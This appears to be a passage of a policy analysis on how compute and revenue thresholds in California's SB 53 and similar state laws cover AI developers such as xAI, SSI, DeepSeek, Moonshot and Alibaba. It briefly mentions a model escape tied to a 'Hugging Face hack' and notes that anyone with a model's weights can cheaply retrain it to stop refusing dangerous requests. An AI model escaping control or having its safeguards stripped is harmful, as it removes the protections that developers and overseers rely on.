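| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | Tens of millions in 2022 | 2023 | No | No, about 2 × 10^25 on outside estimates | No |
| Anthropic | Far below $500 million in 2023 | 2024 | No | Not public | No |
| Anthropic | About $380 million in 2024 | 2025 | No | Not public | No |
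| xAI alone, with Grok 3 | About $100 million in 2024 | 2025 | No | Yes, on outside estimates | No |
| xAI counted with X | More than $2 billion in 2024 | 2025 | Yes | Yes, on outside estimates | Yes |

Only xAI would have counted as large, and only because of advertising and subscription sales from the social network X. LawAI's January 2026 count, which put xAI below the revenue threshold, is therefore hard to accept. LawAI may have left out X's sales, or may have thought that press reports about a private company did not establish them. If those sales count, no developer is known to be above the compute threshold and below the revenue threshold. The remaining candidates are laboratories like SSI, whose compute is unknown.

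The compute test would also have exempted OpenAI in 2023. California chose 10^26 operations with the models of 2025 in mind, and GPT-4 used about a fifth of that. GPT-4 would have exceeded a threshold suited to 2023, such as 10^25, and then only the revenue test would have kept OpenAI out of the large class. GPT-4 and the early Claude models caused no catastrophe, but they were much weaker than the models of 2026, so their record is little evidence that a laboratory exempt today is safe.

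By the same arithmetic, if SSI released a product in March 2027 and its sales grew as Anthropic's did at first, it would stay exempt until the start of 2030. If it had more than $500 million in revenue by the end of 2027, the exemption would end on 1 January 2028.

### Other laboratories with money and few sales

Investors now fund many companies on SSI's model, in which research comes first and products come later, if at all. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of these "neolabs", which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, most of them without revenue. A translation of its report appears in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The best-funded few matter more than the total count. That count includes robotics and scientific-research companies, many of which may never train a model near 10^26 operations, so it greatly overstates how many developers the revenue test exempts.

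| Laboratory | Led by | Money | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation; later in talks for at least $1 billion more at $40 billion or above | No product when it raised the $2 billion; revenue not public |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | Seeking $1 billion at about $10 billion | None reported |
| Flapping Airplanes | Founded in late 2025 | $1 billion at $6 billion | None reported |
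| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion | No product or revenue in July 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Worth over $1 billion within six months of its founding | Only research in its first year |

Thinking Machines Lab is the most likely of these developers to pass the compute test soon. NVIDIA says the lab plans to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, partly to train frontier models. That is more than three times the capacity FutureSearch expects SSI to have in 2028. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks about a $40 billion valuation, which suggest that the lab will be able to pay for the electricity. It is unclear whether its revenue will also pass the threshold. California would not require a safety framework from a lab with a gigawatt of chips and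 $400 million in sales.

AMI Labs is less likely to meet either condition for now. *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, surveyed nine AI companies that reached billion-dollar valuations within six months and found that most had neither a product nor revenue. One of the few with sales made robotic hands.

Ineffable Intelligence shows the risk of replacing revenue with valuation in a coverage threshold. Its first share sale valued it at about $55 million, and a second sale a month later valued it at $4 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026). Adding the $1.1 billion raised in the second sale gives the $5.1 billion in the headlines. Under a valuation threshold, whether the company was covered would have depended on which of the two prices a regulator used. The amount of cash raised is a firmer figure, because a company can spend it on chips.

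Flapping Airplanes could escape the compute test for a different reason. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is trying to train AI with less data and less compute. If it succeeds, it could build a very capable model using well under the 10^26 operations that the test requires.

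## DeepSeek: near-frontier models at low cost

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, has built models within months of the American frontier, apparently using a small fraction of the 10^26 operations that California's compute test requires. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. Unlike SSI, which avoids California's main duties because it sells nothing, DeepSeek would avoid them even with large sales, because its models are not legally frontier models.

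### The final training run of V3

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek (2024) describes V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, or weights. V3 uses only 37 billion of these for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
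|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

A rule of thumb turns the size of a model and its training data into a number of operations. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Pretraining compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens:

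6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of 10^26. The chip hours support the estimate, since 3.3 × 10^24 operations over 2,664,000 chip hours is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a plausible speed for this hardware. The rule ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of thirty for V3 to pass the California threshold.

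On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

### The 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026 and the finished version of the larger model, V4-Pro, on 13 August. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, V4 introduced the company's first new architecture since V3. The models in between reused V3's design, including R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

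DeepSeek (2026) gives the sizes and token counts of both V4 models, so the same rule applies to them.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7% |

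These totals leave out post-training, which California counts. Post-training would take V4-Pro over 10^25 if it used just 3% as much compute as pretraining. To reach 10^26, it would have to use more than nine times as much as pretraining. That is unlikely, but outsiders cannot rule it out because DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives no figure for compute or cost. At V3's price per operation, pretraining V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million.

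### The cost of a run and the cost of a laboratory

The $5.576 million for V3 is the price of renting 2,048 chips for about 57 days. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek warned in the same report, earlier research and trial runs. At the same rental rate, a year of experiments on that one cluster would cost $36 million, more than six times as much as the final run.

DeepSeek probably had many more chips than that. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the stated cost of the run. The estimate depends on how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared, a number outsiders had to infer. Only part of the sum should count toward V3, because servers last for years and can train many models.

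Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use V3 as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting. DeepSeek had improved V3 by training it on the reasoning of a model from its R1 series, but left the cost of making that model out of its $6 million figure. Casper and colleagues conclude that V3 cost much more than that. They are surely right, but the cost of R1's training run does little to support their conclusion, because DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1 had cost $294,000. Most of the spending left out of the $6 million figure went on experiments, data and people. Casper and colleagues would count discarded training runs and data production, but would still leave out staff and hardware purchases.

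American developers' final training runs also cost less than their budgets suggest. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that training Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's $5.6 million run was therefore perhaps five or ten times cheaper than a comparable American one. Comparing that single run with the billions of dollars that Anthropic spent on all its compute in a year makes the gap look far larger.

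The two ways of counting support opposite conclusions about who can approach the frontier. If $6 million is enough, thousands of companies and universities could do it, and no threshold based on money would cover more than a few of them. If it takes more than $1 billion, few could, and a spending threshold could cover nearly all of them. The larger figure better reflects what DeepSeek had to spend, but a competent imitator would pay something closer to the smaller one, because DeepSeek published its methods along with its weights, and an imitator can skip many of the failed experiments. An imitator would still need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for two months.

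### How the cost comes down

The part of V3's design that saves the most computation is an architecture called a mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into many small parts, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store a great deal of knowledge without using all of it at every step. If all 671 billion of V3's parameters had been active for every token, pretraining would have taken eighteen times as many operations, or about 6 × 10^25. V4-Pro uses an even smaller share of its parameters at a time, only 3%.

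Other savings lower the price of each operation without changing the number of operations. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which lets a chip do more operations each second. Its engineers also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated instead of waiting for one another. These savings don't affect a compute test, which counts operations regardless of their price. They do reduce spending, so a developer that got better at them could fall below a spending threshold with no change in its model.

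Better data lets a model learn more from each operation, so DeepSeek's engineers filter what they collect. They also train the model to predict several tokens ahead so that it learns more from each passage. For V4, they changed the optimizer, the procedure that sets how far to adjust each parameter after an error, so that training needs fewer steps.

Reinforcement learning adds abilities after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek's version compares each answer with the other attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. Post-training took only 0.2% of V3's training chip hours, but R1 showed that this stage could add a lot of reasoning ability to the same base model.

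In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. If other methods such as reinforcement learning took over, he expected many more companies to build frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a handful of firms with the biggest clusters. California's rule is less vulnerable to this shift than some because it includes reinforcement learning when counting the computing operations used to train a model. But this helps only if reinforcement learning uses many operations, and DeepSeek got a large improvement from relatively few.

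Generating all those attempts is expensive when each one runs to tens of thousands of words. V4's new design lowers that cost by processing long texts with less computation and memory. With a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the working memory. The savings apply to both reinforcement learning and customer use, because both consist largely of the model writing text.

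### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation is cheap because the developer of the stronger model (the teacher) has already paid for the trial and error that produced the model's ability. In the simplest form of distillation, the weaker model (the student) only has to learn to reproduce the teacher's finished answers.

DeepSeek used a more elaborate form for V4, with its own models as teachers. It first trained separate versions of the base model for mathematics, programming and other fields, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. Then it merged their skills into one student. The student writes an answer itself, and at each token the training procedure compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. It reduces the sum

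Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

where q(x) is the probability the student gives to token x and p(x) is the probability the teacher gives it. The sum is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, and zero when the two agree. Because the student practises on its own answers, it learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes.

It is unclear whether California would count the compute used to train the specialist versions toward the final model's total. The law counts later training that a developer applies to an existing model, but each specialist is a separate version whose parameters never become part of the final model. Casper and colleagues would count this compute because the final model could not have reached the same quality without it. Even then, V4-Pro would reach 10^26 only if training the specialists took several times as much compute as the pretraining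 run.

A developer can also distil from a competitor's model by buying access and collecting the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month.

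V4's model card, which DeepSeek published two months later, does not address the accusation. It says the pretraining data came from public web pages and licensed collections, and that DeepSeek's own research team produced most of the later question-and-answer data, with a small part possibly drawn from users' input. The card mentions no other company's models. But it says the team may have produced the pairs automatically, which could mean many methods, and the public web contains many answers that people have copied from Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's account is also hard to check because only Anthropic can see its logs, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

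Even if Anthropic is right, its figures do not explain why DeepSeek's training is cheap. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, together they would equal 0.002% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. They could have mattered more in post-training, where a small set of excellent answers can teach a model a way of reasoning, but the mixture of experts and the low-precision arithmetic would have saved just as much money without them.

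Whether the teacher's owner consented makes little difference to a compute test. Either way, the student gains the ability and the operations stay in the teacher's total. A law could add a share of the teacher's compute to the student's, but DeepSeek does not know how many operations went into Claude. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the teacher's compute from market prices. They would also exempt models that anyone can download for free, so a developer that distilled from someone else's open-weight model would not have to count any of that model's compute.

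### How far behind the frontier DeepSeek is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the preview of V4-Pro in April 2026. It found that V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, based on reasoning tests.

CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests into one scale, using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and finds the values of both that best fit the results. Every 200 points on the scale triples the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task were more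 than ten times V4-Pro's.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
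| Hard hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro nearly keeps up on the first three tests, which are public. It falls well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public, and on the hacking challenges, which DeepSeek left out of its report. DeepSeek may have chosen or trained for tests that suited its model, or the strong models may all score so close to 100% on the older tests that those tests can no longer separate them, or both. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions, so a badly configured model is an unlikely cause of the gap.

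The hacking result matters most for a law about catastrophes, since large cyberattacks are among the harms SB 53 names. V4-Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges as GPT-5.5, but overall it did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. California's legislators were worried enough about models of GPT-5's generation to pass SB 53 a month after GPT-5 came out. V4-Pro has similar abilities, but on the published figures it was trained with about a tenth of the compute the law requires for coverage.

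### How quickly 10^26 operations become unnecessary

DeepSeek's savings are part of a general trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that improved methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a developer needs 10^26 operations to train a model today, another developer could match it with 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is slightly less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and at V3's price per operation the run would cost under $5 million.

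The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. A LessWrong forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate among developers catching up to a level others have reached. A reply to the post called sixtyfold an overestimate but threefold too low.

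| Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed compute threshold stops covering a given level of ability fairly soon. A developer that is behind can reach that rate only if it knows the better methods, and the leading laboratories no longer publish most of theirs. DeepSeek's reports help other developers fill that gap in knowledge. The estimates come from benchmark scores, and CAISI's results show how much the choice of benchmark can overstate a cheaper model's ability.

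Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the news very bad for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. A reader replied that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

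The exceptions matter because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue then makes it a large frontier developer. But the law requires frameworks and reports only for frontier models, so most of the Claude models of 2026, which are below that threshold, fall outside those duties. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A laboratory that used the same methods but never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

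Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion, blaming reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. California's definition of a reportable incident generally refers to frontier models, so an escape by a model trained with less compute may not count, even if a covered company built it. McCandlish also said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026 and expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors.

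### Whether High-Flyer's revenue would count

If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, V4-Pro would probably exceed it once post-training compute is included. Whether DeepSeek was covered would then depend on revenue, and its own revenue was small until recently. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, which implies about $7 million for all of 2025. By September, annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, helped by a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Liang gave investors that figure, and part of the growth came from changes to the developer API in August (199IT's *The Information：DeepSeek年化收入10亿美元，增长一倍以上* (2026)).

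A yearly rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month. If DeepSeek took in that much each month from August to December, its 2026 revenue would be about $487 million, just below the $500 million threshold. Slightly faster growth in the autumn would put it above. Counting only its own sales, DeepSeek would clearly be exempt in 2026, but whether it was exempt in 2027 would depend on a few weeks' sales.

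High-Flyer's revenue could determine whether California's threshold covers DeepSeek. Liang kept control of DeepSeek when it took its first outside investment in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). He put in a controlling share of the $7 billion, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. If he also controls High-Flyer, the two companies are affiliates and California would add their revenue together, even if neither owns the other.

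It is harder to tell whether High-Flyer's revenue meets the threshold, because a fund's revenue is the fees it charges, not the money it manages. Press reports put the money it manages at around $10 billion. If High-Flyer charges 1% of that each year plus 20% of the profits, a common arrangement, a year with a 20% return would bring in $100 million in management fees and $400 million in performance fees, exactly $500 million in total. Reported returns for 2025 were above 50%, which would put the fees well over the threshold unless much of the money belongs to Liang and his staff and is exempt from fees.

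DeepSeek may already meet California's revenue condition through a hedge fund, as xAI did through a social network. This has no legal effect for now because DeepSeek does not meet the compute threshold. If that threshold fell to 10^25 operations, the hedge fund's revenue could determine whether the law required DeepSeek to have a safety framework, though the requirement might be difficult to enforce against a company in Hangzhou.

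DeepSeek's finances also show how poorly revenue measures ability to pay. The company took in only about $7 million in 2025, but it could draw on a hedge fund's profits and perhaps a billion dollars' worth of chips. By September 2026 it was completing another funding round, this one for $7.5 billion.

### Whether large budgets still decide who leads

Some defenders of size-based thresholds reply that rich laboratories reach each dangerous new ability before lean developers do, so a law that covers the rich laboratories covers the danger. Spending figures give this argument some support. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the mid-2024 price of about $70 million, a training run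 of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for experiments, which help to explain why the leaders are ahead. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are one analyst's choice, and the formula leaves out what a follower can learn from the leader's published work and model outputs. Still, the result is consistent with a single training run costing much less than the work of finding out what to train.

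Judging by CAISI's tests, large budgets still decide who leads, but that doesn't mean covering the leaders is enough. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities and who can use it, and DeepSeek's eight-month lag doesn't make V4-Pro any less able to find a flaw in a hospital's software. The lag does give defenders time to repair their systems using the leading models before a cheaper model with similar abilities arrives, and a framework that made the leaders report new dangers promptly would help defenders do this. Software companies can issue a fix in days, though many customers take much longer to install it. Defences against biological weapons take years to build, so an eight-month delay offers much less protection there.

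Large budgets are also a poor argument for a revenue test. The leading developers stay ahead by spending on research, and revenue doesn't reliably track that spending. When Anthropic was smaller, its spending far exceeded its revenue, and DeepSeek's probably did too. The size of a developer's largest training run is not a good measure of research spending either, since Anthropic can spend nearly $10 billion in a quarter and still release frontier models that each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

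## Chinese and open-weight developers: revenue, reach and enforcement

DeepSeek falls outside the state laws mainly because its training runs are small. Revenue matters more for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot AI, two Chinese rivals that had modest sales until 2026. Low revenue cannot explain why a state law would miss Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company behind the Qwen models, whose group revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, roughly 275 times the $500 million threshold. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish the weights of many of their models, so their sales are a poor guide to how many people use those models.

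### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Z.ai's accounts are public because its shares trade in Hong Kong. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that Z.ai earned 534 million yuan in 2025, or 73.7% of its revenue, from installing models on customers' own machines. Its total revenue that year was therefore about 725 million yuan, or $100 million, low enough to keep it out of California's large class throughout 2026. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, about five times that of a year earlier. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* converts this to $142 million.

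Z.ai's revenue grew even faster over the summer. Its managers told investors that annualized recurring revenue was $1.6 billion in August. The company needed about $60 million a month in the second half of the year, less than half its August rate, to pass $500 million for 2026. Unless its sales collapsed in the autumn, it will meet the revenue condition from 1 January 2027.

Moonshot is private, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors. Its annualized recurring revenue was $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It passed $1 billion in August, after the release of its Kimi K3 model, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by December (杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*). Moonshot's 2025 sales were almost certainly below the threshold. Even if July was no better than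 June and growth stopped in August, sales from April to December 2026 would come to about $500 million, and January to March would add slightly more. Moonshot will therefore probably meet the revenue condition in 2027 as well, though with less room for error than Z.ai.

Z.ai, like DeepSeek, had low revenue but was not short of money. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and raised about HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling shares in July. It was still small compared with the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

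### The compute test still exempts them

Passing $500 million in revenue has no effect on a developer that has never trained a frontier model. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's public description of the model, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, but does not give the amount of training data. By the rule of thumb applied to DeepSeek, pretraining took about 6 × 104 billion, or 624 billion, operations per token. Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly five times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. With 33 trillion tokens, Moonshot would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

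| Developer | Revenue condition in 2026 | Revenue condition in 2027 | Estimated pretraining compute of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Not met | Very likely met | GLM-5.3-Flash: 3% of 10^26 |
| Moonshot AI | Almost certainly not met | Probably met | Kimi K3: about 20%, if it used as much data as V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | Met | Met | Qwen3, its largest open model of April 2025: 5% |

GLM-5.3-Flash is Z.ai's cheaper model. It has 18 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, and the full GLM-5.3 probably used more. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest models closed, so its largest run may be well above the figure in the table. None of the estimates includes post-training, which matters for Moonshot because it trained nine specialist versions of K3 with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model, as DeepSeek did with V4.

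Moonshot is moving towards the compute threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter post by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot's engineers argue that open developers have neglected pretraining and will fall further behind the closed models unless they scale it up. By October the company had a successor with 3 trillion parameters, K3.1 Pro (Deutscher, *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably be Chinese. If the states lowered the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, K3 would probably already exceed it.

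Alibaba could also affect Moonshot's status. It is one of Moonshot's backers (Liu, 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*) and held about 36% of the company according to its accounts in 2024, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. As with Nvidia's stake in SSI, Alibaba's revenue would count towards Moonshot's only if the stake gave it control.

### Who earns the money from an open model

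A company that sells access to a closed model collects every customer's payment. Moonshot published K3's weights in late July 2026, and other companies began selling access to it. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* counts ten or more such providers, including Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Modal. Some may pass requests on to another provider, but many run K3 on their own chips, set their own prices and bill their own customers, so Moonshot may never see the traffic.

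Moonshot has tried to recover some of this income through its licence. Anyone may use and modify K3 and sell services based on it, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller cloud platforms. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3 (China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026)).

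At a 30% royalty rate, hosts would have to sell nearly $1.7 billion of K3 access before royalties alone took Moonshot past $500 million. Fifty small hosts with $19 million in revenue each could sell $950 million between them and owe Moonshot nothing. This arrangement resembles the hypothetical deal between Birch and Cedar, but Moonshot has ordinary commercial reasons for it. The wording of the contracts could also affect how much revenue Moonshot reports, because a company that sells through an agent normally reports the customer's full payment, while one that licenses its product reports only the fee.

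Businesses that run an open model on their own computers often pay the developer nothing. MacroMicro, a research site for investors, counts more than 160,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Many of those are probably experiments that nobody uses, so the count is a better measure of how freely people copy Qwen than of how much they rely on it.

Some American companies rely on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, that Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on a Kimi model, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. In mid-July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models to save money, so its ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.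 The ranking is still evidence that a developer with sales below California's threshold can have many American users.

### What a developer cannot take back

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in four bits each, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in the model, it could withdraw K3 from its own service and stop offering the download, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

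Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. A developer uses additional training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can train it further to stop refusing. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Doing the same to a model of K3's size would cost much more, but only a small fraction of what the developer spent to train the model.

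For an open model, the most useful time to require a risk assessment is before release, and a test based on last year's revenue tends to apply too late. Moonshot's sales were running at only $300 million a year when it was preparing K3, and the model's success pushed them above $1 billion. If K3 had exceeded the compute threshold, Moonshot would not have become a large developer under SB 53 until 1 January 2027, five months after it gave up control of the weights. Like Birch, it would not have had to produce a risk summary for the model it had already released.

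The delay does less harm with a closed model. A company that becomes a large developer in January can still add safeguards to a model it released the previous summer, because every user's request passes through its own servers.

### Whether the laws apply abroad

The definitions in the three laws are not limited to American companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises California's definition of a frontier developer as "anyone" who has trained a model above the compute threshold. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring infer that all three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states, which would include nearly every major developer in the world.

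That is an interpretation of the text, and open weights make it harder to apply. When Moonshot sells a subscription to someone in Brooklyn, it is plainly deploying a model in New York. When a bank in Manhattan downloads K3's weights and runs them in its own data centre, the model is "operating" in New York, but Moonshot has done nothing there and may not know the bank is using it. New York might reply that Moonshot chose to distribute K3 through Hugging Face, which is based in New York City.

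A state court would also need jurisdiction over the company. Under the US Constitution, that generally requires the company to have deliberately done business in the state, and the lawsuit to arise from that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians is good evidence of this, and better evidence than publishing weights online for anyone to download. A developer that only published weights and sold nothing in America would therefore have a better defence than one with American customers.

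### Collecting a penalty from a foreign company

Suppose Moonshot trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027, publishes the weights and ignores California's law. Its revenue and compute would make it a large developer under that law. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about nine hours of sales for a company taking in $1 billion a year.

California's first practical obstacle would be delivering the lawsuit to Moonshot. China objects to foreign courts serving papers by post and requires them to go through its justice ministry, under a treaty that covers civil and commercial cases. The ministry can take many months, and could refuse on the ground that a state's claim for a penalty is not a civil matter. If a court gave judgment against Moonshot in its absence, California would still have to find assets to collect from. Courts in most countries do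 not enforce penalties owed to a foreign government, so California could not collect from the company's property in Beijing.

A court judgment against Moonshot might be enforceable against money that American companies owe it. Creditors with a judgment can often collect from the debtor's customers, so if Microsoft owed Moonshot $50 million in royalties, a creditor could try to collect that money from Microsoft. The revenue-sharing deals could therefore help enforcement more than any change to the coverage threshold, because they would give Moonshot assets in America that it could lose. They would also raise the revenue that counts toward the threshold. A developer that charged no royalties would avoid both effects.

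A state could enforce its law against Alibaba more easily than against Moonshot. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and its cloud business runs data centres in California and Virginia. The state might have to establish which subsidiary was responsible, but it would at least have property to pursue. For now, the compute threshold protects Alibaba more than being Chinese does.

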